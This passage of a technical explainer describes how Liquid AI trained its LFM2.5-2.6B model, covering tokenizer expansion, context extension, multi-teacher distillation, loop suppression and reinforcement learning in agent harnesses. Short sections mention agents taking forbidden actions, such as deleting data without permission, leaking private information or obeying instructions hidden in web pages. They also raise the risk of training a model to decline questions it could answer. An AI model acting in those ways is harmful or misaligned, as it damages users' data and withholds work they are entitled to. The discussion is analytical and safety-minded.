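The swap lowered the average score by 5.8 points. The first stage recovered 4.8 of those points, and the second recovered the rest and raised the score to 3.6 points above where it started. Smith and colleagues think this further gain may come from the extra 400 billion tokens rather than the new vocabulary. Testing this would require training the old version on the same text, and they report no such run.

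In its launch post for the 8B model, Liquid AI calls this adaptation "brief". The two stages total 1 trillion tokens, a twelfth of the number used in the main pre-training run for the 2025 version of the 8B model. Liquid AI leaves the first 600 billion out of the 8B model's published total because those tokens were used to train only the embeddings.

The poorly covered languages improved most. On Global-MMLU, a four-choice knowledge test where guessing gives 25%, the Vietnamese score rose from 35.8% to 47.4% and the Hindi score from 32.0% to 39.6%. French, German and Spanish stayed within about a point of their old scores. Thai, the language with the largest token savings, is not in the test, so it has no quality score.

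The results were more mixed when the model had to write out its answers. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, the Spanish score fell from 69.6% to 56.4%, while French and German improved. With 250 problems per language, some of this is chance, but 13 points is a large drop. The model also got stuck in loops more often, which is a problem just before training it to reason at length. Before the swap, 93% of its test outputs passed an automatic check for repetition, and after stage 2 only 88% did.

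Two other versions of the recipe performed much worse. In one, Smith and colleagues trained the entire embedding table in stage 1, including the copied rows. The score on HumanEval+, a programming test, was 1.8% instead of 43.9%, and only 19% of outputs passed the repetition check. This is likely because the copied rows already matched the frozen layers, and training disrupted that match. In the other version, they used mostly English text in stage 2. Even on MATH500, an English mathematics test, the score was 27.0%, compared with 61.8% for the balanced mix, and the French MGSM score was 10.4%, compared with 71.6%.

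Accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, did not fall in either case. A model answers an MMLU question correctly if it gives the right letter a higher probability than the other three, which it can do even when it can no longer write a coherent solution. An agent has to write its reasoning and its tool calls, so a developer who relied on MMLU alone could have shipped a useless agent.

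### Faster Thai, slightly slower English

Liquid AI reports that a token holds 0.671 Thai characters on average with the old vocabulary and 2.269 with the new one. For a message of 1,000 characters, that gives

$$1{,}000 / 0.671 \approx 1{,}490 \text{ tokens before, and } 1{,}000 / 2.269 \approx 441 \text{ after.}$$

Liquid AI measured LFM2.5-2.6B at 30 tokens per second on a phone. At that speed, 441 tokens take about 15 seconds and 1,490 would take about 50. The token count falls 3.4-fold for this Thai text and 4.0-fold for the Thai web text that Smith and colleagues used. They found a 2.6-fold reduction for Vietnamese and 2.4-fold for Hindi, but only about 1% for English.

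The new vocabulary also fits more text into the context window. A full window of 131,072 tokens holds about 297,000 Thai characters, but would have held only 88,000 with the old vocabulary.

Each token takes slightly longer to generate with the larger vocabulary. Smith and colleagues ran the same 8B model with both table sizes and found that decode speed fell by 7.4% on the GPU of Apple's M4 Max chip, 8.6% on its CPU and 9.4% on a phone chip, the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5. Multiplying the token savings by the relative decode speed gives an estimate of the change in characters per second. On the phone chip, Thai would be generated 3.62 times as fast as before (4.00 × 0.906) and English 0.91 times as fast. Smith and colleagues did not time the two released 8B models on the same Thai text, because the models differ in too many other ways.

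The larger vocabulary therefore disadvantages English speakers to improve the model in languages they may never use. Liquid AI's *Tokenizer Expansion*, a shorter account of the same work, defends this as a deliberate trade-off for the languages and devices the company is targeting. Liquid AI stopped at 128,000 entries because decoding slows quickly as the table grows. On the phone chip, a table of about 192,000 entries reduced decode speed by 26%, and one of about 256,000 by 37%.

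The slowdown is probably smaller on LFM2.5-2.6B, though Liquid AI hasn't published a measurement. The larger table adds about 128 million parameters to each model. The 8B model uses only 1.5 billion of its parameters per token, so the processor has over 8% more to read. The 2.6B model already used all 2.57 billion, so the increase is 5%.

### Extending the window to 128K

Attention can compare a token with any earlier one, but the comparison alone doesn't account for how far apart they are. Liquid AI's attention layers add distance information with rotary position embedding (RoPE). Each query and key is a list of 64 numbers, which RoPE treats as 32 pairs. It rotates every pair by an angle that grows with the token's position, so the match between a query and a key depends on the distance between their tokens.

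The pairs turn at different speeds, like the hands of a clock. For two tokens $p$ positions apart, the difference in angle for pair $i$, counting from 0 to 31, is

$$p \times \theta^{-2i/64} \text{ radians}$$

The number $\theta$ is the RoPE base, which is 1 million in LFM2-2.6B. The fastest pair turns 57 degrees per token, which distinguishes nearby tokens. The slowest takes about 4 million tokens to make a full turn.

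A longer context window produces angles that the model did not see in training. With a base of 1 million, pair 24 turns 59 degrees over 32,768 tokens. Over 131,072 tokens it would turn 237 degrees, and the model has not been trained on most of that range. Raising the base to 5 million slows the pair, so it turns only 71 degrees over the longer distance, and earlier training covered most of those angles. The model still needs further training on long text because some angles are new and it has to pick out the right token from four times as many.

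The value of 5 million comes from another model. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes training with a base of 1 million at 32K and 5 million at 131K. Liquid AI says it raised the base for its own 8B model, but its launch post doesn't give the new value.

The same ZAYA1 report gives another reason to train on longer stretches of text. An example with long written reasoning doesn't fit in 4,096 tokens, so the developer has to drop it, cut off the answer or remove some of the reasoning. But short stretches need less compute, and Liquid AI used them for most of the 8B model's pre-training.

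Liquid AI then extended the context window in two phases. It first trained the 8B model on 2 trillion tokens at 32K, with an emphasis on reasoning, mathematics, tool use and longer documents. After raising the RoPE base, it trained the model on another 400 billion tokens at 128K, mainly long documents and long records of agents at work. This second phase used about 1% of the total training text.

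### What Liquid AI hasn't published about the 2.6B model

Liquid AI says it trained LFM2.5-2.6B on about 34 trillion tokens in total, extended the tokenizer with "the same procedure" as on the 8B model, and had a dedicated phase for the 128K window. It doesn't say how many tokens it used in each stage, what the model scored before and after the tokenizer change, or which model it started from. The starting model was probably LFM2-2.6B, since the layers are identical and the company says it did not retrain from scratch.

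The most important omission is the data mix. The 2025 mix of 75% English, 20% other languages and 5% code has probably changed, because Liquid AI's *LFM2 2.6B* lists eight supported languages and the new model has 16. The wrong mix cut a mathematics score by more than half in the failed English-heavy run on the 8B model. The good results on that model therefore don't guarantee equally good ones on the 2.6B, even with the same procedure.

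Nor does Liquid AI give a date in the base model's card for when the training text ends. For LFM2.5-1.2B, it was mid-2024.

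## Post-training: specialist teachers distilled into one model

LFM2.5-2.6B-Base can continue a text, but it doesn't reliably do what a user asks. Liquid AI turned it into an agent in four stages. It fine-tuned the model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), trained six specialist copies, distilled those specialists into a single model, and finished with reinforcement learning inside real agent programs. For the LFM2 models of 2025, Liquid AI used a simpler recipe of SFT, preference optimization (training on pairs of better and worse answers) and merging (directly combining the parameters of several trained versions).

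Liquid AI's launch post describes the new stages but gives no intermediate scores, so outsiders can't tell how much each stage contributed. The best available evidence is what other groups found with similar recipes.

### Two rounds of supervised fine-tuning

Liquid AI used examples from every domain in the first round of SFT, then concentrated on agentic tasks, reasoning and tool use in the second. The training mix was about seven times as large as the one for LFM2.5-8B-A1B, with more weight on tool use, web search, software engineering and records of agents at work.

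Liquid AI doesn't give the size of either mix. By contrast, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a reasoning model, lists 822,000 tool-use conversations among the SFT examples, with answers from various open models.

The model learns to predict the reasoning and tool calls in a record of the calendar errand. But if every record shows a successful errand, the model gets no practice in what to do after opening the wrong file.

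The checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's parameters) from the end of SFT is the starting point for every specialist and for the student that later learns from them.

### Six specialists

The specialists cover instruction following, math, knowledge, code, tool use and long context. Liquid AI gave each one another round of SFT on a data mix weighted towards its domain, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the result. The program can compare a math answer with the known solution, for example, or count the words in a reply when the user asked for fewer than 200.

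Liquid AI trained the specialists separately so that progress in one domain would not undo progress in another. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Xiaomi and Peking University, reports such a loss in a 30-billion-parameter model trained with RL on instruction following, then math, then software engineering. The final model had 98% of the gain that a separate instruction-following specialist achieved, but only 57% of the math specialist's gain. Its math accuracy had fallen during the software training.

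Separate training produces six models, each good at one thing. A phone has no room for all six, so the developer has to combine their skills in one model.

### Distillation on the student's own answers

The obvious way to do this is to train the student to imitate the specialists' answers. This is off-policy distillation, because the text comes from another model. Its weakness, which SFT shares, is that the student is trained only on situations that arise in the specialists' answers. If the student makes an early mistake that the specialists never make, it has to continue from a situation it wasn't trained on.

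In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and a teacher grades every token. *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares this to having a chess coach grade each of your moves. It compares RL to playing alone and finding out only whether you won, and off-policy distillation to watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice faces.

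Multi-domain on-policy distillation (MOPD) uses several teachers. The student answers a prompt, and the training software sends the answer to the specialist for that domain, so the answer to the calendar errand would go to the tool-use specialist. In a single pass, the specialist calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer, without generating an answer of its own.

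Grading every token makes training efficient. Thinking Machines quotes results from Alibaba's Qwen team, in which RL raised a small model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. Liquid AI could not save this much compute overall because it first had to train its teachers with RL.

By August, the method was well established among makers of larger models. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) used the abbreviation MOPD in January for "Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation". In March, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* used it for "Multi-Domain On-Policy Distillation", the same wording as Liquid AI's. By June, *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also listed DeepSeek-V4, which had more than ten teachers.

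### The per-token objective

Liquid AI has not published its exact loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. The standard form, as in the paper by Ma and colleagues, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_S}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\sum_{v}\pi_S(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}\right]$$

Here $y$ is an answer the student generates and $|y|$ is its length in tokens. At each position $t$, $\pi_S(v)$ and $\pi_T(v)$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to token $v$ after the same preceding text. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many such answers.

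The inner sum is the reverse KL divergence. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and large when the student gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. It is called "reverse" because it weights each token by the student's probability. Ordinary distillation weights by the teacher's probability, which penalizes the student for missing anything the teacher might have written. With the reverse version, the student can concentrate on one good way of answering, which suits a small model.

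Summing over 128,000 possible tokens at every position is expensive. Many developers use only the token that the student actually wrote, $y_t$, and give it the score

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t)$$

Training makes the token more likely if $A_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the notes say that the meeting has moved from Monday to Tuesday, but the student writes "meeting on Monday". With made-up probabilities and one token per word, the scores would be:

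| | meeting | on | Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Teacher's probability | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Score $A_t$ | +0.18 | 0 | −2.30 |

The estimated loss for this answer is the negative of the average score, (−0.18 + 0 + 2.30) / 3 ≈ 0.71. Nearly all of the correction falls on "Monday". Simple RL would have given the whole answer one bad reward and made all three tokens less likely, including the two that were fine.

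The teacher scores each token based on what the student has already written. If the student had first reasoned its way to Monday, the teacher would barely penalize "Monday" in the final answer, because it follows from that reasoning. In an example from Thinking Machines, a student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of thought but barely penalized the wrong answer. This is useful for a model that reasons at length, because the correction falls where the reasoning went wrong.

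### Why the teachers and the student share a checkpoint

According to Liquid AI, feedback from teachers that branch from the student's own checkpoint "stays close enough to the student's distribution to guide learning without destabilizing training". This closeness matters because the student learns only from text it generates. If a teacher would almost never generate such text, it gives most of the tokens a low probability, and the student learns what to avoid but little about what to generate instead.

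Ma and colleagues tested this by replacing their math specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that is better at math. At the start of training, the reverse KL per token was about 0.19, compared with 0.04 with the specialist. The student ended with 45.6% on AIME 2025, about the same as before distillation, whereas the weaker specialist had raised its score to 51.5%. When they scored the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position instead of only the one written, training with the outside teacher collapsed around step 18, and the student's score fell to 0.9%.

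Thinking Machines saw a milder version of the same effect. With Qwen3-8B-Base as the student, the finished Qwen3-8B was a slightly better teacher than Qwen3-32B, which is four times larger.

Liquid AI's reason is therefore sound, but a shared checkpoint doesn't guarantee that the teachers stay close to the student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a teacher also needs to know something the student doesn't. The training that gives it this knowledge moves it away from the checkpoint. A commenter on sergiopaniego's Hugging Face post about the release asked how far Liquid AI's teachers could move before distillation worked less well, but Liquid AI hasn't published a figure.

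How the specialists are trained seems to affect distillation. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) found that a teacher made from the student's base by RL alone stayed close to the student throughout distillation. Liquid AI's specialists also went through SFT, as did those in *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), where Liang, Qu and colleagues trained six specialists from one 35-billion-parameter checkpoint with large-scale SFT followed by RL. Plain MOPD gave their student only 30% of the specialists' average gain. On agentic business tasks, the student's score fell from 72.9 to 69.3, although the specialist had reached 74.6.

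Liang and colleagues raised the 30% to 97% with several changes. They started the student from an average of its own parameters and the specialists', trained it on prompts that a specialist could answer and the original student could not, and gave every specialist equal weight. They also used a frozen copy of the starting student as an extra teacher to limit drift, and finished with a short round of training on the skills that still lagged.

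Xiaomi's results also hint that teachers trained with SFT pass on less of their skill than those trained with RL. In the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, the student beat its teacher or came within a point of it on all six tests where the teacher was trained with RL. The web browsing teacher was trained with SFT, and the student gained only 2.9 of a possible 9.2 points on that test. This is a single test, and browsing may be harder to pass on than other skills.

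SFT before RL doesn't always cause trouble. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training twelve specialists in that order and distilling them stably into a 250-billion-parameter model. Liquid AI's extra SFT round may also have been small, since the company calls it "focused". How well its seemingly plain version of MOPD worked depends on how much drift that round caused and on whether the company used corrections like those of Liang and colleagues. The launch post doesn't mention any.

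### Distillation at two billion parameters

Most of this evidence comes from models at least ten times the size of LFM2.5-2.6B. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Teacher Assignment*, worked at a closer scale. They trained specialists in math, code and instruction following from Qwen3.5 models of three sizes, using RL alone, and compared ways of combining them. The scores are averages over six tests:

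| | 2B | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 24.0 | 47.7 | 57.1 |
| Plain MOPD | 26.6 | 50.3 | 58.4 |
| Distillation from the best single specialist | 28.8 | 50.9 | 58.5 |
| MOPD with rescaled feedback | 29.0 | 52.5 | 59.6 |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 32.9 | 55.9 | 62.6 |

Plain MOPD never beat distillation from the best single specialist, even though all the teachers shared the student's starting point. Li and colleagues traced this to the instruction-following specialist's scores, which varied much more widely than the math specialist's and so dominated the updates. At the start of the 4B run, instruction following accounted for 94% of the combined gradient, the signal that determines how the parameters change. Rescaling each domain's scores by their spread recovered most of the lost math gain.

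Off-policy SFT did best, which weakens the case for on-policy training, but the comparison isn't controlled because the SFT runs differed in compute and token count. Ma and colleagues found the opposite on their 30B model, where the student gained on average 94% of the specialists' improvement with MOPD and 82% with off-policy training. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) suggests a compromise in which the student writes its answers once, before training, and the teacher grades that fixed set. This often worked better than continually collecting new answers.

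So it isn't clear that MOPD was the best choice for a 2.6-billion-parameter model. Liquid AI's six domains include both instruction following and math, so the same imbalance could have arisen, and the company doesn't say whether it adjusted for that. It also doesn't say how it decided when to stop MOPD. NVIDIA reports in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) that some benchmark scores peaked within the first few steps of MOPD and then declined.

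### Antidoom: training a model out of doom loops

On-policy distillation can also make a student's answers longer. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* summarizes earlier studies in which students kept correcting themselves and never finished. This resembles the doom loops that small reasoning models are already prone to.

According to Liquid AI, a loop can develop when a model is uncertain how to continue. The model tends to fall back on words that training has made very likely, such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", which restart the same line of thought. Each repetition makes the next more probable, until the probability of every token in the passage approaches 1. A low temperature makes this worse, because temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At 0 it never does, so the model can't leave the loop.

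Antidoom, which Liquid AI published on 7 July 2026, changes the model's behavior at the point where a loop begins. If meeting notes give two dates, for example, the model might keep writing "Wait, let me check the date again." Liquid AI's software counts this as a loop if the passage repeats at least four times and covers at least 60 characters. It then marks the first token of the first repeat, here the second "Wait", as rejected. It keeps up to 20 plausible alternatives, perhaps "Since" or "Both", from the other tokens to which the model gave a high probability at that position, and marks them as chosen.

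The training method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), raises the probability of the chosen tokens and lowers that of the rejected one at that single position. Using many alternatives keeps the model from replacing one overused word with another. Liquid AI also limits how often the most common overused words appear in the training data, because suppressing words like "Wait" or "So" too strongly makes the model reason worse.

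A MarkTechPost article, reposted by gmagazine, adds that FTPO keeps the scores of the rest of the vocabulary close to their original values. Liquid AI stopped training when the chosen tokens beat the rejected one in 35% of the examples, because longer training tended to damage the model. Generating the examples took about an hour on eight GPUs, and training took one to two hours on a single GPU.

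On an early checkpoint of LFM2.5-2.6B, Liquid AI found loops in 10.2% of answers to hard math and coding prompts before Antidoom and 1.4% after. Test scores also rose, which the company attributes to the reduced looping. Antidoom cut the rate for Qwen3.5-4B from 22.9% to 1%, according to the article on gmagazine, so it isn't specific to Liquid AI's architecture. The treatment can expose new places where loops start, so a model may need another round.

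The launch post for LFM2.5-2.6B doesn't mention Antidoom. It mentions doom loops only in a footnote explaining why Liquid AI ran the rival Qwen models at a higher temperature in some tests. The company had tried Antidoom on an earlier version of the model and published it four weeks before launch, so it probably used it on the released model too. But the 1.4% wasn't measured on the released model, which may have had much more training.

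The recommended settings suggest that loops remained a concern. Liquid AI's model card recommends a temperature of 0.1, which makes loops more likely, and a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. The penalty may, however, just be a default carried over from earlier models. The Antidoom post calls such penalties "a band-aid solution" that can reduce quality. They are especially troublesome for agents, which often have to repeat a file name or a date exactly.

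### Training a model to decline

Small models hallucinate because their knowledge is limited. Post-training can't do much about that, but it can teach a model to say when it doesn't know. Liquid AI trained LFM2.5-8B-A1B to do this in an RL stage on varied knowledge questions, with a reward based on avg@k, the model's average score over *k* attempts at the same question.

Liquid AI hasn't published the reward formula. For example, the reward should favour answering if the model names a company's founder correctly in seven attempts out of eight, and declining if it gives eight different wrong names. Rewarding every refusal equally would teach the model to decline questions it could have answered.

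On AA-Omniscience, the non-hallucination rate rose from 7.46% for the previous 8B model to 63.47%. Converted to outcomes per 100 questions, the two models compare as follows:

| | LFM2-8B-A1B | LFM2.5-8B-A1B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| Declined | 6.9 | 58.0 |
| Wrong | 85.8 | 33.4 |

A model that declined every question would have a non-hallucination rate of 100%, so the rate means little without the number of correct answers. That number rose slightly, which suggests that the new model wasn't refusing more questions indiscriminately. The new model also had far more pre-training and reasons before it answers, but reasoning alone is unlikely to explain the change, since Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a larger reasoning model, had a rate of only 13.87% in the same tests.

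For LFM2.5-2.6B, Liquid AI confirms only that the knowledge specialist's training included "hallucination control". It doesn't mention the avg@k reward or say how the specialist learned to decline questions. Starting the specialist and the student from the same checkpoint probably helped the student learn this skill. A much larger teacher would confidently answer questions that the student can't, and Thinking Machines notes that students can pick up a teacher's confidence without its accuracy. A specialist from the student's own checkpoint knows nearly the same facts, so the student should also decline most of the questions that the specialist declines. The released model's rate of 59% is close to the 8B model's, so the skill seems to have survived both distillation and the later RL.

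## Post-training: reinforcement learning inside real agent programs

Distillation from the specialist teachers gave LFM2.5-2.6B a range of skills, but an agent has to use those skills inside a particular harness, with that program's tools and instructions. In the fourth and last stage, Liquid AI ran the model in live harnesses and trained it on the results with reinforcement learning.

For each attempt, the training software draws a task and picks a suitable harness at random. Liquid AI says it used OpenClaw, Hermes Agent and others it doesn't name. The tasks are office work, such as researching a question, analysing data, managing documents or automating a workflow. Each attempt runs in its own sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and software, so a mistake such as deleting the wrong folder can't affect other attempts. When the attempt ends, the software scores the outcome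 and uses the score to adjust the model's parameters.

### What the model writes in a harness

The job-candidate example in Liquid AI's model card shows the text that passes between model and harness. The prompt lists one tool, `get_candidate_status`, with a description and one required input, the candidate's ID. The user asks for the current status of candidate 12345, and the model writes this call:

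`[get_candidate_status(candidate_id="12345")]`

The surrounding software runs the function and returns a record with the status "Interview Scheduled", the position "Clinical Research Associate" and the date 2023-11-20. The model then writes to the user that the candidate has an interview on that date. The record labels it only "date", so the model inferred that it was the interview date. The example leaves out the reasoning that LFM2.5-2.6B always writes first.

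The model writes the call as a Python list by default, or as JSON, a common data format, if the system prompt asks for it. LFM3 uses a different format, according to Liquid AI's *Tool Use*, so software that reads calls from one generation has to be changed to read calls from the other.

### How GRPO compares attempts

A score of 0.5 means little on its own, because it could be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one. Liquid AI used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the scores. As Song, Bai and colleagues explain in *ClawGym II* (2026), attempt $i$ with reward $R_i$ gets the advantage

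$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

where $\mu$ is the group's mean reward, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation (a measure of how far the rewards spread), and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. As with the token scores in distillation, a positive advantage makes an attempt's tokens more likely and a negative one makes them less likely.

Suppose the model tries the calendar errand four times and gets rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The mean is 0.5, and the standard deviation is

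$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2 + 0^2 + 0^2 + (-0.5)^2}{4}} \approx 0.354$$

| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the meeting and reports the right time | 1 | +0.5 | +1.41 |
| Adds the meeting but reports the wrong time | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds the meeting but doesn't report the time | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds nothing | 0 | −0.5 | −1.41 |

The two half-successful attempts have no effect here, but they would have positive advantages if the other attempts in the group had failed. Every token the model wrote in an attempt gets the same advantage, so unnecessary steps in the best attempt also become more likely.

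If all four attempts get the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The training system described in RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026) lets users filter out such groups. The problem particularly affects small models, which may fail every attempt at a hard task. Partial credit helps, and so does earlier training that makes some successes likely. Song and colleagues found that a model first fine-tuned on example sessions learned more steadily and ended with better scores than one that started directly with RL.

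Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. Rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 produce almost the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 1, namely −0.58 for the first three attempts and +1.73 for the last. If the extra 0.01 is only scoring noise, training still reinforces the last attempt as strongly as it would a real success.

Liquid AI doesn't say how many attempts it put in a group or whether all of them used the same harness. The harness matters because a task may be easier in one program than in another. If two attempts in OpenClaw succeed and two in Hermes Agent fail, scoring all four as one group would credit the model for the difference between the programs. Song and colleagues avoid this by comparing only attempts at the same task in the same harness.

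### The reward and its safety gate

The reward in Liquid AI's training has three parts. Programmatic checks test facts, such as whether the calendar now has a meeting on Tuesday. Another language model acts as a judge, applying a rubric (a list of criteria) to qualities that are hard to check with code, such as whether a report is clear. The third part is a "hard safety gate". The company doesn't say how it weights the first two parts or define the gate.

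Several published scoring systems for agents contain a gate that probably works in a similar way. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, a test suite that Liquid AI also used at launch, calculate

$$\text{score} = s_{\text{safety}} \times (\alpha \, s_{\text{completion}} + \beta \, s_{\text{robustness}})$$

Completion measures how much of the task the agent did, and robustness measures how well it recovered from tool errors. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ add up to 1. The safety factor is 1 unless the agent takes a forbidden action, in which case both the factor and the whole score are 0.

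If the agent adds the meeting perfectly but deletes another appointment to make room, the gate reduces its score to 0. If safety were instead 20% of a weighted sum, the agent would still score 0.8. *ClawTrack* (2026) uses the same formula, arguing that good work should never make up for deleting data without permission or leaking private information.

In GRPO, a gate like this has two weaknesses. An attempt that deletes an appointment gets the same reward of 0 as one that does nothing, so training doesn't discourage the harmful attempt any more than the useless one. And if every attempt in the group breaks the rule, all the rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing. The gate works only when some safe attempts earn a reward above 0.

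A gate also covers only the violations it can detect. Ye and colleagues wrote 125 rules about forbidden actions, but the rules apply to just 86 of their 300 tasks. Their software compares the rules with records of what the agent did. An ordinary judge model missed 44% of the safety violations their full scoring system found. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) describes a similar gate that also looks for prohibited words in the output, and it caps the judge's weight in the rest of the score at 55%.

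Liquid AI hasn't disclosed which actions trigger its gate, whether fixed rules or a judge model detects them, how many training tasks the gate covers, or how often the model triggered it. The word "hard" suggests that a violation sets the reward to zero, but the company doesn't say so.

It also doesn't report whether the gate worked. The launch post, the model card, the Hugging Face announcement and the tool-use documentation contain no safety evaluation of LFM2.5-2.6B, such as a measure of how often it deletes files without permission or obeys instructions hidden in a web page. The closest published measure is the model's average score on Claw-Eval, which includes the safety factor. Since Liquid AI publishes only the combined figure, you can't tell whether the model lost points by being unsafe or by failing to finish. The training method is a reason to expect somewhat safer behavior, but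 no published measurement confirms it.

### Recording tokens without changing the harness

Harnesses are complicated programs, and their makers didn't build them for training models. Developers used to rewrite a harness's logic inside their training software, which takes a lot of work and can leave out details of how the real program behaves. Every harness has to send requests to a model, so in *Polar*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) change the address in the harness's settings to send these requests to a proxy, a program that sits between the harness and the model.

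In the candidate example, the proxy would receive the question and the tool list, convert them to a standard format and pass them to the model. It would store the exact tokens of the model's reply, with the probability of each, and return the reply in the format the harness expects. The harness would then run the tool and send its next request. After the task, the software would join the stored replies into a complete record and attach the reward. This method works even when the harness's source code is secret. Liquid AI describes its own "Harness Proxy" only briefly, but that proxy also records tokens without modifying the harness.

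The proxy has to record tokens because the text alone doesn't determine them. In an example from vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, a model writes the word "HAVING" as the tokens "H" and "AVING". If the training software saves only the text and converts it back to tokens later, it may get "HAV" and "ING" instead. It would then use the reward to adjust the probabilities of two tokens the model never chose. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) warns that this error usually doesn't stop the program, but causes occasional unexplained jumps in the loss and makes the training signal unreliable.

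Tool calls add another problem, because the software that reads a call may correct a small formatting mistake before passing the call on. According to vLLM, training on the corrected text hides the mistake from the model, so the model can't learn to avoid it. The call would then fail for a user whose software doesn't make the same correction.

The solution is to keep the model's original tokens and never recreate them from text. The software converts each tool result into tokens once, adds them to the running sequence and excludes them from the training update, since the model didn't write them. In the candidate example, training would change the probabilities of the model's reasoning, call and answer, but not those of the interview record.

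This gets harder when a harness rewrites the conversation, for example by replacing old messages with a summary when the context window fills up. The model's next reply then follows text it never wrote. Hugging Face recommends treating everything up to the last rewrite as part of the prompt and training only on what comes after, which may be a few hundred tokens out of tens of thousands. Liquid AI checks that each record is one continuous sequence, but doesn't say what it does with records that aren't. If it discards them, the model has had less practice with very long tasks.

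### Why Rollout Routing Replay doesn't apply here

Liquid AI used SGLang to generate text and FSDP to train the model. Two such programs can calculate slightly different probabilities for the same tokens because they do the arithmetic differently. Song and colleagues correct for this difference by multiplying each token's loss by the ratio of its training probability to its generation probability, up to a limit. If a token had a probability of 0.50 during generation and the training program calculates 0.55, the factor is 1.1.

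The differences can be much larger in a mixture-of-experts model, where a router chooses a few experts (blocks of parameters) for each token. A tiny difference in the router's scores can change which experts it picks. In RadixArk's example, a token goes through experts 2 and 7 during generation but 2 and 8 during training. The update then changes expert 8, which wasn't used to generate the token, and leaves expert 7 unchanged. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) introduced Rollout Routing Replay (R3), which records the experts used during generation and makes the training program use the same ones.

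Liquid AI's launch post for LFM2.5-2.6B lists R3 among the features of the company's training system. But this model is dense, so it has no router and no expert choices to replay. RadixArk says R3 "does nothing" for such a model, so R3 can't explain any of LFM2.5-2.6B's scores. Liquid AI was probably describing a system that it also uses for its mixture-of-experts models. The exact token records and corrections for small differences in arithmetic still matter for a dense model.

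### Training and testing in the same harness

Liquid AI used the OpenClaw harness both to train LFM2.5-2.6B and to test it. It ran BrowseComp+, a web research test, inside OpenClaw, and PinchBench, another launch benchmark, measures how well a model works "as the brain of an OpenClaw agent". LFM2.5-2.6B had therefore practised with the same tools and instructions, which would give it an advantage over any rival that hadn't, though this doesn't imply that it saw the test questions during training.

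Song and colleagues measured how much such practice is worth in other programs. They trained versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, either in OpenClaw or in a simple agent loop that they had written themselves, and tested each version in both:

| Training | Score in OpenClaw | Score in the simple loop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 | 41.7 |
| In OpenClaw | 62.6 | 51.4 |
| In the simple loop | 50.3 | 59.9 |

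Training in OpenClaw raised the score by 17.5 points there and by 9.7 in the simple loop, so a little over half of the gain carried over. When training took place in the simple loop, less than a third of the gain carried over to OpenClaw. The OpenClaw gains include the effect of a short round of supervised training, so they don't come from RL alone.

Other results range from almost no transfer between harnesses to nearly complete transfer. *Orchard* (2026) reports that Scale-SWE, a software engineering agent, produced invalid output in every harness except its own. Training in many harnesses, however, can nearly eliminate the drop in performance in unfamiliar ones. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) created variants of a harness by changing its instructions, tool names, output format, handling of old messages and working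 procedure. They trained one copy of a 30-billion-parameter model in a single variant and another copy in 18. The model trained in one variant scored 59.8 in that variant but averaged only 48.1 in 18 variants it hadn't seen. The corresponding scores for the model trained in 18 variants were 59.6 and 58.6.

This supports Liquid AI's decision to pick harnesses at random, though the benefit depends on how many it used and how much they differ. A few harnesses may provide much of the benefit. Bai and colleagues got most of the improvement in a smaller 4-billion-parameter model with three well-chosen variants, and training in all 243 possible variants worked worse than training in 18. Random mixing may also not be the best method. *Harness-S* (2026) describes a more selective way to train Qwen3.5-4B that beat a fixed mix of harnesses when tested in Claude Code and OpenClaw, though the model still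 scored lower in both than in its training harness.

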